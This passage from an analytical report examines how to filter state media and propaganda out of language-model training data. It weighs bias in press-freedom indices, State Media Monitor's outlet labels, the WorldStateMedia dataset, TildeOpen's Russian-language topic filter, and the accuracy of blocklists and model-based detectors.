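Royce's figures end in 2021, and the US government cut foreign aid sharply in 2025, so they may not reflect Freedom House's present budget. Losing federal money would weaken the charge that Freedom House depends on the US government, but it could also leave less to spend on researching countries that few analysts know well. V-Dem has long relied on Swedish and other European research funders. Reporters Without Borders has received grants from European governments as well as from foundations and private donors. Neither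 has depended on one government as much as Freedom House did, though most of their public money also comes from the West.

Funding gives an organisation a motive for bias, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Royce acknowledges that Freedom House reported a decline in American democracy under President Trump, so it does not simply praise its main funder. American conservatives accuse it of a different bias. The Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* argues that Freedom House's reports are unfair to conservative parties in five democracies, including the Republicans in the United States and Likud in Israel. Both accusations could be true, because an organisation can be biased against conservative parties and still favour its country's allies.

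### Tests of whether allies score higher

Researchers look for this kind of bias by comparing one set of ratings with another. Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, did this for 1972 to 1988 with eight measures from three raters. Raymond Gastil and Leonard Sussman worked for Freedom House, and Arthur Banks ran a separate archive of political data. The model treats each rating as the sum of three parts:

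**rating = (a × true level) + (b × the rater's own bias) + random error**

The number a measures how strongly a rating reflects the true level, and b measures how strongly it reflects the rater's bias. Each rater scored several aspects of democracy, so the model can estimate bias from how much more one person's scores resemble each other than the true levels would explain. Bias accounted for almost 40% of the variation in one of Banks's measures and roughly 10% in Sussman's ratings of print media. The true level accounted for 94% of the variation in Gastil's ratings of political rights.

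Bollen and Paxton then examined which kinds of country each rater favoured. In 1980, Gastil's bias was 0.88 standard deviations lower for Marxist-Leninist countries than for others, and Sussman's was 0.72 lower, after allowing for characteristics such as religion, wealth and age. Banks's bias was 0.82 higher for Marxist-Leninist countries. These figures are in standard deviations of each rater's bias, so the published scores need not have moved by nearly as much. By 1988 the difference in Gastil's bias had shrunk to 0.38 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

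Gastil also tended to favour Christian countries and traditional monarchies. The amount of American news coverage a country received made no consistent difference, so the bias seems to have come more from how the raters judged information than from how much they had.

The three raters all worked in the United States but had opposite biases about communist countries, so being Western did not give them a single political outlook. However, the model could not detect any bias that all three shared. The results also concern small operations that have since changed a great deal. Gastil led the Freedom House survey until 1989, whereas the 2022 edition involved 128 analysts and 50 advisers.

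Steiner, a political scientist at the University of Mainz, tested more directly whether Freedom House favoured countries friendly to the United States. Steiner compared Freedom House's scores with those of several other indices and checked whether the differences were related to countries' ties with the United States, such as alliances. The evidence of bias was strong and consistent up to 1988. From 1989 it was weaker and less consistent, though there were still hints of some bias. The later data mostly stop in 2000, and Steiner warns against applying the result to recent editions.

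The pattern appeared with several benchmarks and measures of friendship with the United States. Steiner therefore considers it implausible that the pattern arises because Freedom House is more accurate than the other indices and the United States gets on better with real democracies. But Steiner deliberately leaves aside whether all the indices share a Western idea of democracy, since comparing them with each other can't reveal it.

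Bush found a similar bias by comparing Freedom House's ratings with those of Polity, an academic index that rates countries on a 21-point scale. Countries aligned with US foreign policy tend to do better with Freedom House, according to *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, a newspaper summary of the research. Royce says the analysis measured alignment by votes in the UN General Assembly and covered 1972 to 2004.

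Royce's own test uses 2,864 observations up to 2018, each covering one country in one year. It predicts a country's Freedom House score from a democracy score, built from two parts of Polity, and a score for friendliness with the United States, estimated from UN votes and arms sales. All three scores run from 0 to 100. A country 10 points more democratic scored 6.5 points higher with Freedom House, and a country 10 points friendlier with the United States scored 4.0 points higher. The effect of friendliness was 41% as large as that of democracy in 1972–1991, 70% in 1992–2013 and 84% in 2014–2018.

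If this is right, the bias has grown since the Cold War, whereas Steiner found that it had weakened by 2000. But Royce's result assumes that two parts of Polity are accurate. They cover competition for office and political participation, while Freedom House also assesses the press, the courts and freedom of assembly. A government that holds contested elections but jails journalists should therefore score worse with Freedom House than on Royce's measure. If the United States has bad relations with such governments, its friends will appear to get a boost from Freedom House even when every country has been judged fairly.

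The estimated bias against Russia depends heavily on the benchmark. Freedom House scored Russia 72 points lower than Royce's measure did in 2016–2018, which Royce counts as bias. V-Dem also rates Russia very low, and Royce rejects it as a benchmark partly for that reason, noting that it gave Qatar a higher liberal democracy score than Russia in 2024. But V-Dem is a Swedish project with a different method, so its low rating is at least some evidence that Russia's score isn't peculiar to Freedom House. Both indices could be biased against Russia, but choosing a benchmark because it rates Russia more highly can't show that they are.

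The evidence of bias in Freedom House's ratings is therefore good for the Cold War, moderate for the 1990s and inconclusive for later years. None of these tests covers the finer-grained scores that Freedom House has published since 2019. Their results also can't be applied to V-Dem or Reporters Without Borders, which use different raters and methods.

### Language models as raters

If human raters are biased, a developer might ask a language model to score countries instead. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index. On average, every model rated press freedom lower than the index did. DeepSeek's ratings were the closest to the index but were still lower for 71% of countries, while ChatGPT's were lower for more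 than 90%.

The models also tended to favour their developer's home country. The last column below shows how many points higher a model rated that country than its treatment of other countries would predict.

| Model and home country | Average difference from the index | Extra points for home country |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (United States) | −16.8 | 8.1 |
| Gemini (United States) | −16.8 | 9.5 |
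| Falcon (United Arab Emirates) | −16.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen (China) | −16.0 | 9.2 |
| Mistral (France) | −11.9 | None (harsher than predicted) |
| DeepSeek (China) | −5.6 | 11.5 |

DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points higher than the index did. The American models generally rated countries lower than the index did, and their extra points for the United States only partly offset this. Each model has only one home country, so some of these differences could reflect something unusual about that country. But Gemini and Falcon rated China lower than expected while both Chinese models rated it higher, which makes a real home bias more likely.

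In general, the models' ratings fell furthest below the index for the countries with the freest press. Based on Loaiza and colleagues' results, ChatGPT would give about 18 to a country that scores 30 on the index and about 59 to one that scores 80, so the gap would grow from 12 points to 21. Some of this may be a statistical effect, because the index score appears on both sides of the calculation, and any random error in it makes the models look harsher on high-scoring countries. The index may also be too generous to free countries, and the study has no other benchmark to check it against.

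Loaiza and colleagues suspect that the training data are partly responsible. Journalists in free countries often write about threats to the press, while censors elsewhere suppress such reports, so the training data contain more complaints about the countries with fewer problems. A language model is therefore an especially poor choice for filtering state media, because its ratings would reflect the same gaps in the data that the developer was trying to correct.

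The choice of model would also affect which countries' news is excluded. Suppose a developer excludes news from countries that score below 40, and one country scores 55 on the World Press Freedom Index. Based on the study's averages, ChatGPT would give that country about 38 and DeepSeek about 50, so only ChatGPT's rating would exclude it. The developer could use the index to correct for how much lower each model generally rates countries, but would then depend on the human raters again. This correction also wouldn't remove the extra points for the home country.

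### What a bias towards allies does to a filter

Random error makes a filter less accurate, but it affects allies and rivals alike. With a cut-off of 40 and the standard error of 4 points assumed earlier, a country whose true score is 42 has a 31% chance of being wrongly excluded. If ten American allies and ten rivals all had that true score, the filter would wrongly exclude about three from each group.

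If the raters also give allies 3 points too many and rivals 3 points too few, an ally's chance of wrongful exclusion falls to 11% and a rival's rises to 60%. The filter then excludes about one ally and six rivals, although all twenty countries are equally free. The total number of mistakes rises only from about six to seven, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the change.

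If the indices favour Western countries and their allies, filtering by them would remove too much text from rival countries. If an ally and a rival had a border dispute, the model would be more likely to learn about it from the ally's newspapers, and it might present their account as neutral. Random errors in the scores can also remove one side of a dispute, but they don't consistently remove the same side across many disputes.

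Combining indices can make the unequal treatment of equally free countries worse, even though the combined score looks more precise. Averaging four indices with independent random errors would halve the standard error to 2 points. But if all four had the same 3-point bias, averaging would leave that bias unchanged. An ally's chance of wrongful exclusion would then fall below 1%, and a rival's would rise to 69%.

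Before excluding anything, a developer could run a version of Steiner's test on the countries near the cut-off, comparing the chosen index with others and checking whether the differences correlate with alliances or UN votes. A clear correlation would be a reason not to use the index for those countries. No correlation would be less conclusive, because the comparison can't detect a bias that all the indices share. The developer would still need evidence about who controls the news in each country.

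## From a country's score to a label on a news outlet

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about one member of a group from a figure that describes the whole group. Average income is higher in Norway than in Portugal, but many Portuguese people earn more than many Norwegians, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's salary. A developer who excludes a newspaper because its country has a low press-freedom score makes the same mistake, because no one can tell who controls a particular newspaper from a national score, even one free of error and bias.

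A country's score can also change a lot while control of its outlets stays the same. Qatar rose from 105th in the World Press Freedom Index in 2023 to 75th in 2026, according to State Media Monitor's *Qatar*. Reporters Without Borders attributes the rise to reforms since the 2022 World Cup, but State Media Monitor found no reform of how the country's main media are governed, funded or edited. In 2026 it kept its "state-controlled" or "captured" label on all six organisations it follows there.

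### Mistakes in both directions

Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who lost power in 2026, had many outlets of both kinds. The Euromedia Ownership Monitor, which tracks who owns European media, describes a state media system and a market one of about equal size. On that estimate, a filter that either kept or excluded all Hungarian media would misjudge about half of it. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, puts the share under the government's control at over 80%, so the size of the error depends on what one counts. The mix also varied within the country. A pro-government foundation called KESMA published the only regional daily in each of the 19 counties, while Budapest had Tilos Rádió, an independent community station.

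For exiled outlets, it is also unclear which country's score to apply. The Reuters Institute reports that staff of The Online Citizen, a Singaporean news site that moved to Taiwan, set up a second site there called Gutzy Asia, which mainly covers Singapore. A filter could give Gutzy Asia's articles Taiwan's score based on the publisher's location or Singapore's based on their subject, and the index has no rule for choosing between them.

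The opposite mistake is to keep state-controlled text because it comes from a free country. South Africa ranks 21st of 180 in the 2026 index, the highest in Africa. But its government runs a news service, SA News, from a department in the Presidency, and State Media Monitor classes the public broadcaster SABC as captured. One of the largest private newspaper groups, Independent Media, regularly republishes stories from China's state news agency Xinhua, according to State Media Monitor's *Independent Media* (2025). A rule that excluded Chinese outlets and kept South African ones would keep those stories in the corpus.

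A country filter would also let through privately owned partisan newspapers in free countries, and an outlet filter built on State Media Monitor would miss most of them.

### How State Media Monitor decides on a label

The media researcher Marius Dragomir started the database in 2004, and a team at the Media and Journalism Research Center now maintains it. For each outlet, the team asks three questions:

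- **Funding:** Does direct state support, through subsidies or government advertising, make up at least half of the annual budget?
- **Ownership and governance:** Does the government own a majority of the outlet, or appoint most of its board on political grounds?
- **Editorial control:** Does the government prevent journalists from making their own editorial decisions?

The answers determine which of seven categories the outlet belongs to.

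| Category | State funding | State governance | State editorial control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Xinhua (China) |
| Captured public or state-managed | No | Yes | Yes | Mediacorp (Singapore) |
| Captured private | Yes | No | Yes | Dar Al Sharq (Qatar) |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Yes | Yes | No | Polish Television |
| Independent, state-funded | Yes | No | No | Teleradio-Moldova |
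| Independent, state-managed | No | Yes | No | NHK (Japan) |
| Independent public | No | No | No | KBS (South Korea) |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. The only combination without a category is an outlet that the government neither funds nor governs but whose coverage it controls. A newspaper that avoids criticising the president because of threats would therefore not fit neatly into any category.

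State Media Monitor ranks its evidence in three tiers. Annual reports and laws come first, then press, academic and NGO reports, and finally interviews and investigative reporting. This works well for funding and ownership, which are usually documented. State Media Monitor calls editorial control the most difficult factor to assess. First-tier evidence of it is a law or official statement that makes the outlet a propaganda organ. Few governments are likely to issue one, so the team must often judge from reports and interviews. It must also judge whether an outlet applies safeguards, such as an editorial statute, in practice, because it counts only those that are applied.

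The team analyses an outlet's content only "in specific contexts", so most labels describe the institution and its relations with the government. A developer who uses these labels to delete articles is assuming that the articles reflect those relations.

### Two labels that could have gone differently

The Singaporean state owns Mediacorp, the parent company of Channel News Asia (CNA), through an investment company, appoints its directors and gives it about S$380 million a year, according to State Media Monitor's *Singapore*. State Media Monitor labels Mediacorp "captured" instead of "state-controlled" because it could not establish from free public records whether this money makes up half of the company's income. Al Jazeera doesn't disclose its accounts either, but outside estimates put the Qatari state's share of its funding above 90%, as State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network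 (AJMN)* (2024) notes, and it is labelled "state-controlled". A filter that removed only state-controlled outlets would delete Al Jazeera and keep CNA, partly because Singapore's published accounts are incomplete.

CNA is also the most trusted news brand in Singapore, with a score of 78%, according to The Online Citizen's *CNA named Singapore's most trusted and most-used online news brand* (2026). Audiences can trust an outlet that lacks independence, perhaps because it is accurate on most subjects. A filter based on trust surveys would therefore select quite different outlets from one based on control.

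The label on South Africa's Independent Media is harder to defend. State Media Monitor classes the group as "captured public or state-managed". But in the ownership structure reported in 2013, a private company held 55%, a South African state pension investor held 25%, and two investors linked to the Chinese state shared the other 20%. The two states are unrelated, and even their combined stakes fall short of a majority. The profile mentions no board majority appointed by the government, and the group's income is officially commercial. The pension investor has also spent years in litigation trying to recover its money, which would be unusual if the government controlled the group.

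The editorial evidence is stronger. It includes the Xinhua stories, agreements to share content with Chinese state media and complaints of interference from the group's own staff. The team may well be right that the group isn't independent, but someone who applied the published thresholds strictly could put it outside the captured categories. The decision affects a lot of text. South Africa ranks seventh in the world for English-language state-media pages in FineWeb, partly because of Independent Media's site IOL.

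### No reliability figures

More than 600 researchers have contributed to the State Media Monitor database since 2004. Its methodology contains no inter-coder reliability figures and no mention of having two people label the same outlet separately. A developer who uses it has no estimate of how likely an outlet is to be mislabelled, whereas V-Dem's users can estimate how likely a country is to fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

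A raw percentage of agreement would also look better than it was, because State Media Monitor places about 84% of its outlets in the controlled or captured categories. Two people who split outlets into "controlled" and "independent" at random, in those proportions, would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

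If two coders agreed on 90% of outlets, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A developer could run this test fairly cheaply by asking two people to apply the published criteria to a hundred outlets without seeing the existing labels.

Carragher compared State Media Monitor's labels with a similar classification derived from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Outlets classified as state-controlled using Wikidata usually had that label in State Media Monitor too, but the Wikidata classification missed many other outlets that State Media Monitor labels state-controlled. The agreement supports the labels in clear cases, though Wikidata's volunteers may have relied on the same reports. State Media Monitor publishes its reasons for many labels, so an editor who disagrees can dispute a specific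 reason.

### Matching the labels to web pages

To filter data using a broadcaster's label, someone must first link the label to web addresses. Li and colleagues did this for WorldStateMedia, a dataset they released in October 2026. They started with 640 media organisations and the 1,910 channels, newspapers and agencies these organisations run. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed a web address for each, and the researchers checked every proposal by hand and searched for the right address when the model was wrong. This produced 1,183 addresses.

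They then extracted every page from those addresses in the two FineWeb corpora, and kept only countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000. This left 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many of them are repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Counting each page once leaves 58 million.

The list of addresses is probably incomplete. State Media Monitor's 2024 survey covered 601 organisations with nearly 7,000 media assets, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024). Several radio stations may share one website, so fewer addresses are missing than the asset count implies. India hardly appears in WorldStateMedia because its state media are mainly on radio and television. Some outlets have an address but no label.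 Only 9.6% of Cambodia's 1.09 million English pages have a label, so the developer would have to choose a default label for the remaining pages, about a million.

The rise in controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, is easy to misread as a flood of propaganda. State media of every kind made up 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares of each group gives the following picture:

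| Per 10,000 English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From controlled state media | 14 | 18 |
| From independent state media | 22 | 1 |

Pages from controlled outlets became slightly more common, while pages from independent outlets almost disappeared. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, and by early 2017 nearly 40 of every 10,000 English pages came from controlled outlets. Their share of the whole corpus then declined as other web content grew. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of web crawling.

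An exclusion filter could remove the 18 pages, but a developer would have to negotiate with publishers such as public broadcasters to get back the 21 that have gone. These figures cover only state and public media, so they don't show how the balance changed across news as a whole.

### When the label changes but the text does not

WorldStateMedia applies each outlet's 2025 label to every year back to 2013. This makes little difference for most outlets, but the US Agency for Global Media changed from independent to state-controlled in 2025, so all of its roughly 9.2 million English pages in the dataset are labeled state-controlled, including those from before the change. If these pages repeat across crawls as often as English pages do on average, they represent about 2.4 million different pages.

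President Trump ordered the agency cut to its legal minimum on 14 March 2025. Only the last four of FineWeb's more than a hundred English crawls came after that order. Nearly all the relabelled pages therefore come from the period when the agency's broadcasters had editorial independence, contrary to the new label.

Even for 2025, some of the evidence of editorial control appeared only after the label. State Media Monitor initially based the label on frozen funds, purged management and direct control by the administration. In January 2026, NPR reported that an executive had urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. In March, four Voice of America journalists sued, alleging that managers made the broadcaster publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. State Media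 Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), as revised in October 2026, bases the current label on reported interference in Voice of America's coverage.

The revised page also limits the label to the broadcasters that are part of the government, Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia are separate non-profit companies that receive government grants, and State Media Monitor now says they need their own assessments. WorldStateMedia gives all of them the agency's label. Radio Free Asia publishes news in Uyghur and Tibetan on subjects that China censors (Defense One, 2025). A filter that used the agency's label to remove state media from Uyghur text would delete this journalism along with Chinese state media.

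The World Press Freedom Index is not independent evidence for the agency's label. In June 2026, State Media Monitor cited the United States' fall to 64th place in the index as support for the label. Reporters Without Borders had named the cuts at the agency's broadcasters as one reason for that fall. A developer who counted the index and the label as two pieces of evidence would partly be counting the same events twice.

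State Media Monitor's label for Polish Television (TVP) moved in the opposite direction after a change of government, from state-controlled (2022 to 2024) to independent (from 2025). Applying the 2025 labels to older pages would therefore keep TVP's articles from years when State Media Monitor considered it controlled, while deleting Voice of America's reporting from its independent years.

The Polish upgrade is uncertain. State Media Monitor's *Polish Television (TVP)* calls it provisional because the broadcaster is still in liquidation and did not choose its leaders through an independent competition. *TVP S.A. broadcasts under scrutiny by the National Broadcasting Council* (Kaleta, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the national broadcasting regulator published "No editing, no procedure, no balance", a critical study of TVP's current affairs programmes.

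Such moves are common. In its 2025 survey, State Media Monitor also upgraded NHK in Japan and two Indonesian broadcasters from controlled or captured to independent, and downgraded broadcasters in Spain and Montenegro and a Greek news agency. The number of controlled or captured outlets hardly changed, from 505 out of 601 to 512 out of 606, because the changes largely cancelled out. A researcher measuring the global trend can ignore them, but a filter based on these labels would delete or restore an outlet's whole archive with each change.

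Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to apply historical labels to earlier crawls. This would help, but a crawl can include articles published years before it. A Voice of America report from 2016 could appear in a crawl from April 2025 and get the later label. The developer would need to find each article's publication date, and would also need labels for the years before 2022, because the published histories of individual outlets only begin that year.

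### Country rules and outlet rules in six countries

Suppose one developer excludes all news from countries that score below 55 on the World Press Freedom Index, the bands "difficult" and "very serious". Another excludes outlets that State Media Monitor classes as controlled or captured. The table applies both rules to state and public media in six countries. The 2026 scores and labels come from State Media Monitor's *South Africa* and *Polish Radio* and its pages on Qatar and Singapore. Hungary's rank comes from Telex's *RSF* (2026), and its outlet's 2025 label comes from WorldStateMedia. The American rank and band come from The Standard's *Press freedom at lowest level in 25 years*.

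| Country | 2026 index | Outlet labels | Country rule | Outlet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Satisfactory (77.95) | SABC and Independent Media captured; government news service controlled | Keep | Exclude |
| Poland | Satisfactory (75.52) | TVP and Polish Radio independent, provisionally | Keep | Keep |
| United States | Problematic (64th) | Voice of America controlled; others independent | Keep | Exclude some |
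| Hungary | Problematic (74th) | State media controlled or captured | Keep | Exclude |
| Qatar | Problematic (59.79) | Al Jazeera and two others controlled; three newspaper groups captured | Keep | Exclude |
| Singapore | Difficult (44.57) | Mediacorp and SPH Media captured | Exclude | Exclude |

The rules disagree completely about three countries (South Africa, Hungary and Qatar) and partly about the United States. They agree on Poland and Singapore. Of WorldStateMedia's 28 million English pages from these six countries, the country rule would keep about 16.8 million (60%) that the outlet rule would exclude. The six countries aren't a representative sample, and the rules would agree far more often about places like Norway or Eritrea.

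Moving the cut-off changes how often the two rules give different results, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the country rule excluded only the "very serious" band, below 40, it would keep Singapore as well, and the rules would differ on five of the six. With a cut-off at 70, they would differ only on South Africa and part of the American output, but the country rule would also exclude every private newspaper in the United States, none of which appears in these page counts. Even the cut-off at 55 is drastic, because Reporters Without Borders placed more than half the world's countries below it in 2026.

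In WorldStateMedia, Singapore, South Africa and Qatar together supply 11.9 million of the controlled English pages, more than the 10.6 million from Russia and China, the countries a developer who adopts the outlet rule probably has in mind. Much of what the filter removed would therefore come from CNA, IOL and Al Jazeera. A company that didn't intend this would have to use the seven original labels, which the dataset preserves, or review the largest outlets one by one.

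Events in Hungary will soon show how quickly either rule can be updated when a country's media changes. Péter Magyar, whose party won the April 2026 election, announced that the government would suspend the state media's news services until it could ensure their objectivity, according to CEETV's *Magyar vows to suspend Hungarian state media news output* (2026). If State Media Monitor later upgrades these outlets, a developer should apply the new label only to what they publish after the reform and keep the old label for their archives.

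## From a list of outlets to the text that is removed

A filter deletes individual documents, so it can remove the wrong text even when the outlet is labeled correctly. A page on a government website may contain only a weather forecast, and a manufacturer's website may carry paragraphs from a government script. The developers of TildeOpen, the Latvian model mentioned earlier, describe their filter in unusual detail, so readers can trace these errors.

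### How TildeOpen's filter worked

Bergmanis and colleagues trained TildeOpen from scratch on 2 trillion tokens in 34 languages. Russian is one of the 17 languages they most wanted the model to handle well, so they could not simply leave out Russian text.

Bergmanis and colleagues first filtered by web address. For each language, they looked through the 300 most common domains and used public blocklists and their own to remove unsafe or low-quality sites. The lists included outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. The researchers describe removing the sanctioned and restricted sites as a legal obligation.

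The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team sorted the documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a version of the word-based grouping described earlier. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The finished corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, slightly more than all the distinct Macedonian text in the corpus.

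This method counts words and ignores their order, so it can identify what a document is about but not which side it takes. Li and colleagues found Russian state media writing that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian state media writing that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Articles containing these sentences would probably fall into the same cluster. Li and colleagues used a different clustering method to group facts from the two countries' native-language state media into 247 topics, and 236 of those topics contained facts from both sides.

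The search results in *SWARM* give a rough idea of how much harmless text a topic filter removes. The searches covered 20 Kremlin narratives about subjects such as the war, sanctions and LGBT rights, and about half the searches used the propagandists' own wording. Even so, only 36% of the Russian-language pages supported the narrative. The other 64% rejected it, reported on it neutrally, gave both sides or were about something else. Search engines rank pages, so a training corpus could have a different mix. But if the proportions were similar, nearly two thirds of the text a topic filter deleted would not be propaganda for the narrative that prompted the deletion.

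### The case for treating Russian differently

Bergmanis and colleagues give two main reasons for their extra filtering of Russian. One is the Pravda network, which they say published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models. But the network publishes in many languages, and the address lists already exclude its sites in all of them. The network is therefore a good reason to have the lists but a weaker reason to delete whole subjects from Russian text.

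Their stronger argument is that censorship makes Russian web pages about the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights one-sided, even if many Russians disagree with the state. Under a law from March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war can go to prison for up to 15 years, and a law from December 2022 effectively bans disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. This is a sound reason to distrust the balance of the text. It applies less clearly to history, unless the deleted clusters dealt only with periods whose discussion the Russian government polices closely.

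Deleting the clusters doesn't correct the balance, however, because they would also contain articles about the war by exiled journalists and Russian speakers abroad. Without either side's articles, the model has to rely more on what it learned about the war in Ukrainian, Latvian or English. A Latvian developer may reasonably prefer that, but the model will also have learned from less Russian-language criticism of the war.

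The team knew of no earlier effort to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way. The developers of Lapa, the Ukrainian model described earlier, also removed propaganda, but only from the text they added to an existing model. Outsiders can't check whether the large companies filter out such propaganda. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models for their methods of filtering out harmful text. It lists ten models whose reports mention no such method, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

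It is also unknown whether TildeOpen's filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test it directly with an ablation (training the same model again without the filter and comparing the two), because a single training run took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. They also did not test the model for political bias, explaining that most bias tests exist only in English and that translated versions would measure American stereotypes in countries where those stereotypes mean little. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda, and that such strict filtering may have reduced its knowledge of Russian society and culture.

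Cheaper tests were possible. The team could have trained two small models on the Russian data, one with the deleted clusters and one without. They could also have asked TildeOpen the same questions about the Russian government in Russian and in Latvian, as Waight and colleagues did with other models and languages. TildeOpen would first have needed some training in answering questions. The lack of local bias tests is not much of an obstacle, because asking whether a leader is an autocrat makes sense in any language.

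### Turkish, Serbian and Hungarian

Bergmanis and colleagues say that people can and do express a range of views on these subjects in the media environments of their other languages, which include Turkish, Serbian and Hungarian. The table uses Li and colleagues' counts for the multilingual companion to FineWeb, which is one of TildeOpen's sources.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages | Controlled pages per 1,000 pages |
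|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 9 |
| Hungarian | 3.1% | 99.8% | 31 |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% | 31 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 5.1% | 99.9% | 51 |
| Serbian (Latin) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 67 |

By this measure, controlled outlets' share of web text is three to seven times as large in the other three languages as in Russian. A developer who prioritized languages for extra filtering by that share would start with Serbian and end with Russian.

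These figures don't refute the claim, because the share of state media doesn't measure what other people are free to write. The Russian-language web is so large that state media make up only a small part of it, but the private sites are subject to the same censorship laws. In Hungary, by contrast, some independent outlets kept working under Viktor Orbán. The claim is probably right that someone writing in Hungarian could criticise the war in Ukraine without going to prison. It is less convincing as a reason to apply no extra check to the other 33 languages, because a crawler can still collect a one-sided sample from a country where dissent is legal. The 2025 labels may also be wrong for some older pages.

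### What a list of addresses misses

TildeOpen's developers added the topic filter because propaganda remained after they had used the address lists. Such lists can miss a lot of state text. Waight and colleagues searched the addresses of the matching documents in their Chinese data for Chinese government domains and 3,383 Chinese news sites, and found only 12% of the documents on those sites.

Suppose a developer has a million Chinese documents with the same proportions as CulturaX, the corpus that Waight and colleagues searched. About 16,400 (1.64%) would contain matching state text. Of these, about 1,970 would be on known government or news sites. Excluding those sites would leave the other 14,430 in the data.

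The list would also delete a lot of other text, because these sites supply 7.64% of the Chinese documents. A narrower list could cover only gov.cn, the Chinese government's domain, and the court news site chinacourt.org. Together they supply 1.65%, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*.

| Per million Chinese documents | All known government and news sites | Only gov.cn and chinacourt.org |
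|---|---|---|
| Documents deleted | 76,400 | 16,500 |
| Deleted documents with matching state text | About 1,970 | At most 1,970 |
| Deleted documents without it | About 74,430 | At least 14,530 |
| Matching documents left in the corpus | About 14,430 | At least 14,430 |

At most 12% of the documents the narrow list deletes would contain the matching text, and under 3% of those the broad list deletes. Deleting 76,400 documents at random would remove about 1,250 matching ones, and the broad list would remove only about 1.6 times as many.

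Waight and colleagues did not make this calculation, and combining their figures this way has weaknesses. Their match undercounts the state's influence because it covers only scripted news and articles from one Communist Party app. The 1.64% comes from all 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, while the figures for websites cover only the 141.1 million with reliable addresses. The calculation for the narrow list also assumes that the researchers' list of news sites includes chinacourt.org. That list is incomplete, so a developer with a more complete list would catch more than 12%.

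Whether the other deletions are mistakes depends on the filter's purpose. Chinese officials presumably wrote most of gov.cn, so a developer who wanted to exclude everything a government publishes would accept losing all 16,500 documents. But a developer who wanted to remove only centrally scripted news would delete at least seven unrelated documents for every one that contained such news.

Adding a website to the list would remove only a little more of the text, because the text is spread across so many sites. The ten websites with the most matching documents account for less than 1% of all the matches. Some, such as the state news agency Xinhua, are obvious choices for a blocklist. But a list of state media would not include the biotech company, machinery manufacturer and fiction site that are also in the top ten, each with more than 1,500 matching documents.

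Deleting every document that matches state text would catch these pages, but it would remove too much. Most matching documents overlap with a state article only in places. When research assistants compared matched pairs, they most often judged that there was no single central subject, usually because the web page combined several unrelated pieces of text. Deleting a page with two paragraphs of government script and eight of something else would remove mostly other text.

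### Judging the content of each page

Lists of Russian propaganda sites do better but still perform poorly. *SWARM* tested a blocklist that combined four public lists. The blocklist flagged 15% of the pages but found only 35% of those that supported a propaganda narrative, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative the coders were checking. It worked much better in Russian than in German, where it caught almost nothing.

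Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which argued that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and backfire on Europe. The coders followed their rules correctly when they labelled it as supporting a narrative that the Kremlin promotes. But the argument is also an ordinary opinion in a free press, and people with no sympathy for the Kremlin hold it. A filter that detected Kremlin narratives perfectly would delete this article, which is a reason to doubt whether a developer should want such a filter.

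Available detectors miss many supporting pages and wrongly flag others. The best model in the *SWARM* tests, GPT-5.4, found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged were supporting. The smaller models flagged too many pages, often treating any article on a propaganda subject as if it agreed with the propaganda.

Even with GPT-5.4, a larger share of the deleted pages would be harmless in a corpus where propaganda is less common. In *SWARM*, 18% of the pages supported a narrative, and GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the rest. If only 5% of the political pages in a corpus were supporting and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 political pages GPT-5.4 would correctly flag about 35 of the 50 supporting ones and wrongly flag about 52 of the other 950. About 60% of the deleted pages would then be harmless.

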